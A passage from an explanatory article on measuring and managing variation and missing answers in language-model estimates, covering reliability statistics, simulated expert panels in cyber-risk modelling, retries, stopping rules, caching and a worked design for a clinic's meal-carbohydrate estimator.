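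Tian measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between prompts instead of differences between repeats. The typical model scored 0.93 when Tian used one answer per prompt, and 0.99 when Tian averaged all the repeats. The second figure follows from the first. If one answer has reliability r, the mean of k answers has reliability

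kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.93 and k = 8, the formula gives 0.99. Repeats help more when single answers are less reliable. For Phi-4-mini, r was only 0.53, and the formula predicts 0.90 for eight answers.

Wording had a much larger effect. Tian calculated how much higher each model rated AI systems than humans on each quality, such as creativity. These gaps correlated at 0.98 between odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, but at only 0.53 on average between two different wordings and 0.56 between English and Chinese. The 0.53 should be compared with the 0.98, since both are for gaps. The 0.93 is for the ratings themselves, which usually agree better than differences between them.

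If the wordings were interchangeable, the same formula would predict a reliability of 0.82 for an average over four of them (r = 0.53, k = 4). Repeating one wording more times wouldn't produce that gain. Changing the format can matter even more. When the models rated humans, AI systems and four other things together in one prompt, the gap in moral judgement shifted by 2.6 points in favour of humans.

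In the earlier rice example, the mean estimates for three versions of the photograph had a standard deviation of 4 grams, and runs within a version had a standard deviation of 1 gram. If a developer has twelve calls and wants the average over all the versions users might send, using all twelve on one version gives a standard error of √(16 + 1/12), or 4.0 grams. Using four on each of three versions reduces it to √(16/3 + 1/12), or 2.3 grams.

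### Simulated experts in cyber-risk models

Pooling estimates is especially tempting when there is no true value to check them against. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could increase the damage from nine types of cyberattack. Its models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps.

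Experts estimate each factor for criminals who use an AI system, given the hardest benchmark task that the system can solve. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make. Nine human experts worked on this scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Having experts cover all nine scenarios would have taken far more of their time, so the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their place.

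In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of five imaginary experts with the help of another model. One was a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission. For each profile, the estimating model first analysed the benchmark task and what an AI system able to solve it could do for an attacker. It then set a plausible range, checked whether it was being over- or under-confident, considered what its figure would mean in practice and gave a final estimate. They set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage variety and collected one estimate per profile for each question.

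In the methodology paper, the researchers pooled the five estimates of each factor by taking their arithmetic mean, which is the simplest method. For the total risk, they kept each expert's answers together. They turned each best guess and range into a probability distribution. Then they picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the total, repeating these three steps many times.

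Combining each expert's answers before averaging across experts can change the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and the damage per attack, and another thinks it will multiply each by ten. Their totals are 4 and 100 times the original risk, which average 52. Averaging each factor first would give 6 × 6 = 36 and hide the fact that the experts' totals differ by a factor of 25.

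On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together, so if three quantities are each 50% lower, the total is 87.5% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

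That doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The human estimates had flaws too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Agreement on one scenario is also weak evidence for the simulated estimates in the other eight, which one human expert reviewed for plausibility.

The simulated experts differed less from each other than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could be real agreement or a lack of diversity among the profiles. The simulated estimates also rose less steadily with task difficulty. An AI system that can solve a harder task can, by assumption, solve the easier ones too, so it should never be less useful to an attacker, yet some estimates fell as the tasks got harder. The researchers offer several explanations, including that the model focused on each task's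 relevance to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts also saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates.

Random noise could be part of the explanation. Suppose repeated runs of one profile have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the harder task should raise the estimate by 5. With one run from each of five profiles, the average for the harder task would be lower than the average for the easier task about one time in five. Because each profile answered only once, the design can't separate differences between profiles from differences between runs. Running every profile several times would separate them and show whether the profiles add any variety.

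### A panel of experts or one judgement repeated

Researchers disagree about what a set of runs represents. Some treat it as something like a panel of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. Its simulated experts have different profiles and share their reasons over several rounds, and it reports encouraging results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. In early tests, Murray and colleagues found no significant improvement from a second round, and they used only one round. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses using simulated experts to replace or supplement human ones within a structured process.

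In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of people described in sentences containing "even" or "only". The model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. It gave every "only" sentence a 5 in every run, while people averaged 4.31. In a smaller test, its answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. They conclude that differences between the model's runs are noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently.

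The experiment shows that many runs can contain almost no variety, but it used one model and short, simple sentences. Other items produce wide spreads, as the paella did in Street's study. A wide spread is still hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same split, such as 60–40. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* notes that a model's probabilities for two brands could reflect either the market shares it learned from its training data or the strength of a single preference.

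Averaging estimates improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors cancel. If five human experts have biases of +10, −5, +15, −10 and +5 grams, their average has a bias of only +3 grams. If a model has a bias of +10 grams, the average of five runs, or five hundred, still has a bias of +10 grams. The runs vary independently around the model's own average, but their errors around the true value are not independent because they all include the same bias.

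Human panels aren't free of shared errors either. If the errors of n experts have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

experts with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two.

Disagreement among people can also reveal things that repeated runs don't. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts saw the same benchmark results but drew different conclusions about how much the AI system would help someone write malware. Some experts had made slightly different assumptions, and one question that came up was whether the system could solve a task once or consistently. The organisers could then define the scenario more precisely.

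Repeated runs of one prompt are best treated as repeated measurements of one judgement. Giving the model different expert profiles could add some of the variety of a panel, but only if the profiles change the bias and not just the wording. The cyber-risk results give reason to doubt this, since the simulated experts often gave lower quantities than the human experts and varied less. A direct test would compare the average of five profiles with the average of five plain runs on questions with known answers, to see whether the profiles reduce the error. Using different models may help more, unless they share the same error.

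### Pooling when some runs are missing

Suppose a developer makes ten runs and gets seven numbers: 42, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 and 58. Their mean is 50 grams. Since missing runs are rarely a random sample, the result should read "50 grams, from 7 of 10 runs" and include the causes of the three failures. Calling the model again until there are ten numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because it would produce more answers of the kind the model already gives.

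Bounds show how much the missing runs could matter. If any plausible estimate for this meal lies between 20 and 120 grams, the lowest possible mean of all ten runs is

(7 × 50 + 3 × 20) / 10 = 41 grams

and the highest is (7 × 50 + 3 × 120) / 10 = 71 grams. The width of this range is the share of missing runs times the width of the plausible range, or 0.3 × 100 = 30 grams.

The median gives tighter bounds and doesn't require assuming a plausible range for the missing numbers. The median of all ten runs would be 46.5 if the three missing numbers were very low and 53.5 if they were very high. The median can be bounded this way as long as fewer than half of the runs are missing.

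Filling the gaps with the average of the other runs is misleading because it understates the variation between runs. In this example, the mean would stay at 50, but the standard deviation would fall from 5.6 to 4.5, as if three more runs had each returned 50. Filling gaps can also make a result look more secure than it is. In Tian's audit, filling the missing ratings with neutral values left AI systems' lead on productivity almost unchanged, at 0.6 points, but that lead could reverse under Tian's worst-case check. Under the same check, humans' overall lead of 0.5 points could become a lead of 0.4 points for AI systems.

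Worst-case bounds assume that every missing answer lies at the same extreme, so they are often too wide to support a decision. They are still useful for checking whether the decision would be the same at both ends. If it would, the missing runs don't affect it. If not, the developer needs to find out why the runs failed before relying on the average.

Bounds also assume that each missing run would otherwise have produced a number. This may well be true when a faulty safety filter caused the refusal. But if the photo shows a closed lunchbox, the model has no basis for an estimate, and the count of missing answers is more informative than any average.

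An average weighted by token probabilities can hide non-response in the same way. In the earlier example where null had a probability of 0.70, the weighted average after rescaling the probabilities of 40 and 50 grams is 43.3 grams, which doesn't show that null was the most likely answer. The developer should record the probability of null alongside the average.

A missing answer can shift later numbers onto the wrong items. Conde and colleagues found that a model given a list of words sometimes skipped one, such as a taboo word, and continued with the next. A program that matches answers to words by position would then give every later word the rating of the word after it, and averaging several such lists would mix ratings of different words. Asking the model to repeat each word beside its number shows which words it skipped, but Conde and colleagues warn that the extra output can make the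 estimates worse and recommend checking for this. They avoid mismatched ratings by sending each word in a separate call.

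## Building a system that tolerates variation and missing answers

A developer can build a system that keeps most bad answers from reaching users, even though they can't stop a language model's answers from varying or going missing. The design decisions depend on each other, so it helps to make them in this order: what the model should do, how large an error is acceptable, how many runs to make, what to do when the results differ, and what the user sees.

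### Leave the arithmetic to code

In the rice example, the model can identify the food and estimate its weight, and ordinary code can do the rest. If the model returns "cooked rice, 150 grams", the code looks up 28 grams of carbohydrate per 100 grams and returns 42 grams. The lookup and the multiplication give the same result for the same input, so only the food and the weight can vary between runs.

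*Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* measures how much this can help when a model's estimates don't scale fully with the stated weight. In a test on 168 foods, four of the seven models overestimated the energy in portions a quarter of the usual size by 47% to 130% and underestimated it in portions four times the usual size by 20% to 34%. When code multiplied each model's figure for the energy per 100 grams by the weight, the typical error of those four models for these portions fell from a factor of 1.47–2.43 to a factor of 1.20–1.38. Repeating the original question wouldn't have helped, because the whole distribution of answers had shifted. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which already handled the weights well, did slightly worse with the new method because its figures per 100 grams were typically 9% too low.

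A food database could supply those figures instead, but it doesn't always improve the total. In *Open-KNEAD*, Coburn, Yue and colleagues (2026) had an open Gemma model estimate meals from photos, either directly or by listing the foods and matching each to an entry in a US database. Matching reduced the average energy error from 122 to 111 kilocalories on American meals but raised it from 164 to 187 on Australian meals, which the database covers less well. Listing the foods still reduced the average error in portion weight for the Australian meals, from 254 to 175 grams. It also leaves a record that a dietitian can check item by item.

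### When the model writes the code

If the model writes new code for every request, the results again vary between runs. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same data-analysis task, using 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write Python code that merged the files, identified reappointments, calculated the reappointment rate for each department and year, tested whether that rate was related to the number of appointments, and drew a chart. The researchers tried one long prompt and a series of five shorter ones, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They ran each combination of model, prompt format and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts, although GPT-5-mini accepted only a temperature of 1.

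Runs with identical settings gave different results, even at temperature zero. The estimated relationship between appointments and reappointments varied in size and direction. In most runs it wasn't statistically significant, which matched a human analyst's finding, but a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. The estimates formed clusters, probably because they depended on early choices such as how to sort the records or handle missing values. The instructions left these choices open, much as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might.

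Nearly all the output files had the right columns and valid values, so a format check would have passed them. The five-prompt version failed more often than the one-prompt version, because one broken script stopped all the later steps. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with one prompt and none with five. Temperature had no consistent effect on completion.

The study covers one task and one dataset, and unlike coding agents, the models couldn't run their code and fix errors. A result that differed from the human analyst's wasn't necessarily wrong. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the distribution of results. A simpler fix for an estimation system is to have the model write the code once, review it, and use it for every item.

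### Checks before a result counts

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) proposes confining variation to fixed parts of a process. Within such a part, the model may take any path and produce any draft, but a draft becomes official only after it passes an exit check. People set the check's conditions before the run, and the model can't change them. The check covers only properties that matter later, so two drafts that share those properties count as equivalent.

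In one example, a coding agent adds a test for invalid bank account numbers to payment software. One run meets all seven exit conditions. A second fails because it uses an unapproved library, and a third passes with differently written code. The check misses anything its conditions don't cover. If no condition mentions lowercase letters, two accepted versions may handle those letters differently.

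Mandl and colleagues invented the example and ran no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether the method makes a process more reliable.

The method suits results that are easier to check than to produce. A program can test code, but it can't check an estimate of 42 grams against the food in the bowl. It can only catch impossible answers, such as a meal with more sugar than carbohydrate. If a result is hard to check and its effects are irreversible, as with an insulin dose, the proposal calls for human approval or for not using a language model.

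### Set the tolerance from the decision

The acceptable error depends on what someone will do with the number. For a person who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 20-gram error changes the dose by 2 units, but in a food diary it may not matter. If there is a cut-off, the acceptable error also depends on how close the estimate is to it. With a pass mark of 50, a spread of 5 points can change the result for an essay that scores 52 but not for one that scores 80.

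The tolerance has to cover both bias and spread. Suppose the typical error may be at most 10 grams, and tests on weighed meals show a bias of 8 grams. By the error formula for averages, the standard deviation of the final estimate can be at most √(10² − 8²), or 6 grams. If single runs have a standard deviation of 12 grams, the system needs to average four of them. If the bias were 10 grams or more, no number of runs would be enough.

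It is best to set the tolerance before seeing any results. Li did this for daily energy intake, allowing an average error of at most 10% and requiring about 95% of individual days to fall within 30% of the true value. Five of the eight models met the first limit when given photos from before and after each meal. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the second, by a narrow margin.

### Stop early when the runs agree

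Easy items need fewer runs than hard ones, so a system can save money by checking answers as they arrive and stopping once they agree. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) relates such methods to sequential hypothesis testing, a branch of statistics about reaching a reliable decision from as few observations as possible. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used the model's confidence as well as its answers to decide when to stop. On five sets of reasoning problems, this reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of a vote among all 16.

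Those problems have exact answers. For numeric estimates, the rule must define how close is close enough. The system in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the answers from their own median. It accepts the median when

1.4826 × MAD / median ≤ 0.11

The constant makes the result comparable to an ordinary CV when the answers follow a bell curve. Suppose five answers for the protein in 100 grams of chicken are 29, 30, 31, 32 and 280 grams. The median is 31 and the MAD is 1, so the left side is 0.05 and the system accepts 31 despite the outlier.

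The system waits for at least five usable answers and makes at most 20 calls. The researchers tested it on 4,560 facts about ingredients, with 50 calls for each. With this rule and similar ones for non-numeric facts, 52% of the facts passed at the first opportunity and 64% within 20 calls. But 21% of those that passed within 20 calls no longer passed after 50. The system checks for agreement after every answer, so the answers have many chances to agree by luck.

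A low minimum carries a similar risk. If a model answers 40 grams half the time and 80 grams the other half, three runs will all agree 25% of the time, and five runs 6% of the time.

Agreement is better evidence when the runs differ in some way that shouldn't affect the answer. The method in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) can stop after two samples if a solution in words and a computer program give the same result. A food estimator could use a different wording for each run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a reason to vary the runs. It tested models on rating language learners' replies. Five repeats agreed closely for every combination of prompt and model, and differences between repeats made up only 6.7% of the total variance. Disagreement between models about which replies were more appropriate made up 9.5%, which repeating the same prompt on the same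 model would not have revealed.

### What retries can recover

If a call returns no number, the program can retry it. Retrying works best when the failures are scattered across items. In all three of these invented systems, 30% of first calls fail.

| Pattern of failure | Unanswered after 1 call | After 2 calls | After 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call fails independently 30% of the time | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
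| 10% of items always fail, the rest fail 22.2% of the time | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| The same 30% of items always fail | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Logging second calls helps tell these patterns apart. Of the items that failed once, 30% fail again in the first system, 48% in the second and all in the third.

Retrying until a number appears selects the runs in which the model guessed. Suppose the model returns null for a closed lunchbox in 80% of runs and a guess in the other 20%. A program that makes up to ten calls has an 89% chance of getting a number, and the user won't know that the model usually returns null.

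This selection can also bias the estimate. Suppose the model treats a bowl as standard in 60% of runs and answers 40 grams. In the other 40%, it treats the bowl as deep, which would give 70 grams, but it returns null in three quarters of those runs. If every run gave its number, the average would be 52 grams. If the system retries after each null, the numbers it collects average only about 44 grams, because most come from runs in which the model missed the bowl's depth.

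The program should therefore retry only technical failures, such as a busy server or a missing bracket, and treat a refusal or a null as a result to record. The ingredient system counts nulls and malformed replies separately, and stops after five nulls in a row or three malformed replies.

### When the runs disagree

When an item's estimates vary widely or repeatedly come back null, the system needs information from outside the model, and the user may be the easiest source. The answer to "Is this one serving or two?" can resolve uncertainty that twenty more runs would not.

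The ingredient system searches the web next and sends the item to a person only if the search fails. It also checks that the figures are consistent, for instance that an ingredient doesn't contain more saturated fat than total fat. With these searches and checks, its nutrient amounts had a median error of 10.1%, compared with 31.9% for the median of repeated answers alone. The model declined 46.9% of questions about nutrient amounts in uncommon ingredients, but only 16.7% for staples, so reviewers will probably see mostly uncommon ingredients.

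If nobody can review an item in time, the system needs a safe default. If the estimate is for an insulin dose, the system should show no number and ask the user to count the carbohydrates another way. In a food diary, leaving the meal out and marking the daily total as incomplete is better than entering zero, which would count the meal as carbohydrate-free.

### Show a range

The range that users see should be based on errors on items with known values, because the model's own spread is usually too narrow. In the energy study, the middle 80% of a model's probability distribution contained the reference value for only 4% to 67% of questions, depending on the model.

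Li's results can give a better range. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimated energy for a day was between 0.76 and 1.29 times the true energy on about 95% of days. If its estimates for a day add up to 2,000 kilocalories, the true total is probably between about 1,550 (2,000 / 1.29) and 2,630 (2,000 / 0.76). This range applies only to meals and photos like those in the trial.

When the answers form two clusters, the app should show both instead of one wide range.

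### What caching does

A cache stores an answer and returns it whenever the same request arrives. This saves money and gives the user a stable number, but it doesn't make that number more accurate.

Suppose 1% of runs give an outlier, and someone logs the same saved breakfast photo every day. Without a cache, that person would see three or four outliers a year. With a cache that stores the first answer, 99 out of 100 such users would never see an outlier, but the hundredth would see the same one every day.

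The app should therefore store only answers that have passed the agreement check, along with the date and the versions of the model and the prompt. It should delete the stored answers when either version changes. A cache that matches only identical files will also miss a second photo of the same meal.

### Tests, alarms and model updates

An ordinary software test expects one exact value, but a test of a model's estimate should accept a range based on the tolerance. Single runs can still fail by chance. If 95% of runs on each item fall within the range, 40 tests with one run each have only a 13% chance of all passing. Using the median of five runs for each test raises that chance to at least 95%.

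Tests should use the same procedure as the live system. A guide on Indeed's engineering blog gives the example of a model that chooses between two labels and is right in 70% of runs. A majority vote among three runs is right about 78% of the time, so a test of single runs would understate the accuracy of a system that uses the vote.

The guide recommends comparing two versions of a system using three or five runs per item and a cluster bootstrap. The developer draws a new sample of items at random, with replacement, keeping all the runs for each item together, and recalculates the difference between the versions. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these differences gives a range of plausible values for the difference. If that range excludes zero, the difference is probably more than noise.

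Extra runs on an item help less when they tend to give the same result, just as extra experts help less when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, five runs give an interval only about 23% narrower than one run does.

Failed replies belong in the test results too. Li didn't repeat calls that returned malformed replies, and scored each one as equal to the model's worst error. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 11 such replies among 802 meals accounted for most of the difference between average errors of about 19% and 22%.

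After launch, the non-response rate needs its own alarm, because the average estimate can look normal while missing answers increase. Suppose 5% of calls usually return no number. On a day with 1,000 calls, the expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7 if calls fail independently. A count above 71, about three standard deviations over the expected count, is a good reason to investigate. Failures tend to cluster on certain items, so limits based on counts from normal days are safer. A sudden fall to zero is also worth investigating, because the model may be returning guesses where it used to return null.

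Before switching to a new model version, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same items and compare their error, spread and rate of missing answers. A hosted model can also change without notice, so it is sensible to repeat the test every week or so.

### Would a stronger model make this unnecessary?

Stronger models make some of these steps unnecessary. Earlier researchers found that looking up foods in a database substantially improved the estimates of 2023 models, but Coburn and colleagues found that the direct estimates of 2026 models could be as good or better. In the energy study, gpt-oss-20b, the only model that reasoned before it answered, scaled its estimates almost in proportion to the weight without help from code.

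Even the strongest models in Li's October 2026 study gave different estimates for the same meal. The larger model wasn't always more accurate. With photos from before and after the meal, Gemini 4 Argon had an average error of 18.2%, compared with 16.7% for the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Setting the reasoning effort to high reduced the error of Claude Haiku 5.5 by 4.2 percentage points, but it changed the error of the other seven models by less than one point, at up to 4.3 times the cost.

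*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks for AI agents. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. This is only indirect evidence, because the tasks weren't numeric estimates and stronger models have appeared since.

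A stronger model also can't supply information that is missing from the photo. It might return null more often for such meals, and the system would still need a way to handle them. If tests show that a new model's spread is far below the tolerance, the developer can reasonably cut the number of runs to one while keeping the checks and alarms.

### A worked specification

This hypothetical estimator is for a clinic whose patients photograph their meals. A dietitian reads the weekly carbohydrate totals, and nobody uses them to dose insulin.

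| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model's task | List each food and its weight, or return null with a reason |
| Code's task | Look up the carbohydrate per 100 g, multiply and add |
| Tolerance | Typical error of at most 15 g on 100 weighed meals |
| First round | Three calls, each with a different wording |
| Accept | Three numbers within 10 g of each other |
| Stop | Two or three nulls |
| Otherwise | Two more calls; accept if at least four of the five give a number and all the numbers are within 15 g of each other |
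| Retries | One per call, for technical failures only |
| Result | The median, with a range based on errors in the tests |
| Fallback | Ask the patient for the missing information, then send the meal to the dietitian; show "not estimated" until then |
| Cache | Accepted results only, until the model, prompt or food table changes |
| Alarms | Daily non-response below 2% or above 8% of calls, or a daily mean more than 10% from its usual value |
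| Recheck | The 100 weighed meals, every week and before any model update |

Suppose that out of 100 meals, 70 pass after three calls and 5 stop because of nulls. The other 25 get two more calls, after which 15 pass. That leaves 15 meals for the patients to clarify. Their answers settle 11, and the dietitian reviews the other 4. The dietitian also checks a random 1% of accepted meals, because runs that agree can still be wrong.

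The average is (75 × 3 + 25 × 5) / 100, or 3.5 calls per meal. At an assumed $0.004 per call, that costs 1.4 cents, not counting the few retries. If a review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, it costs $2, so five reviews per 100 meals add 10 cents per meal. The expected total is 11.4 cents per meal, nearly 90% of it for the dietitian's time. Making two extra calls for every meal would add 0.8 cents per meal and would pay for itself if it prevented one review in every 250 meals.

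If patients did use the estimates to dose insulin, the clinic would need a much smaller tolerance. The app would also have to ask the patient to confirm every food and weight before it showed a total.
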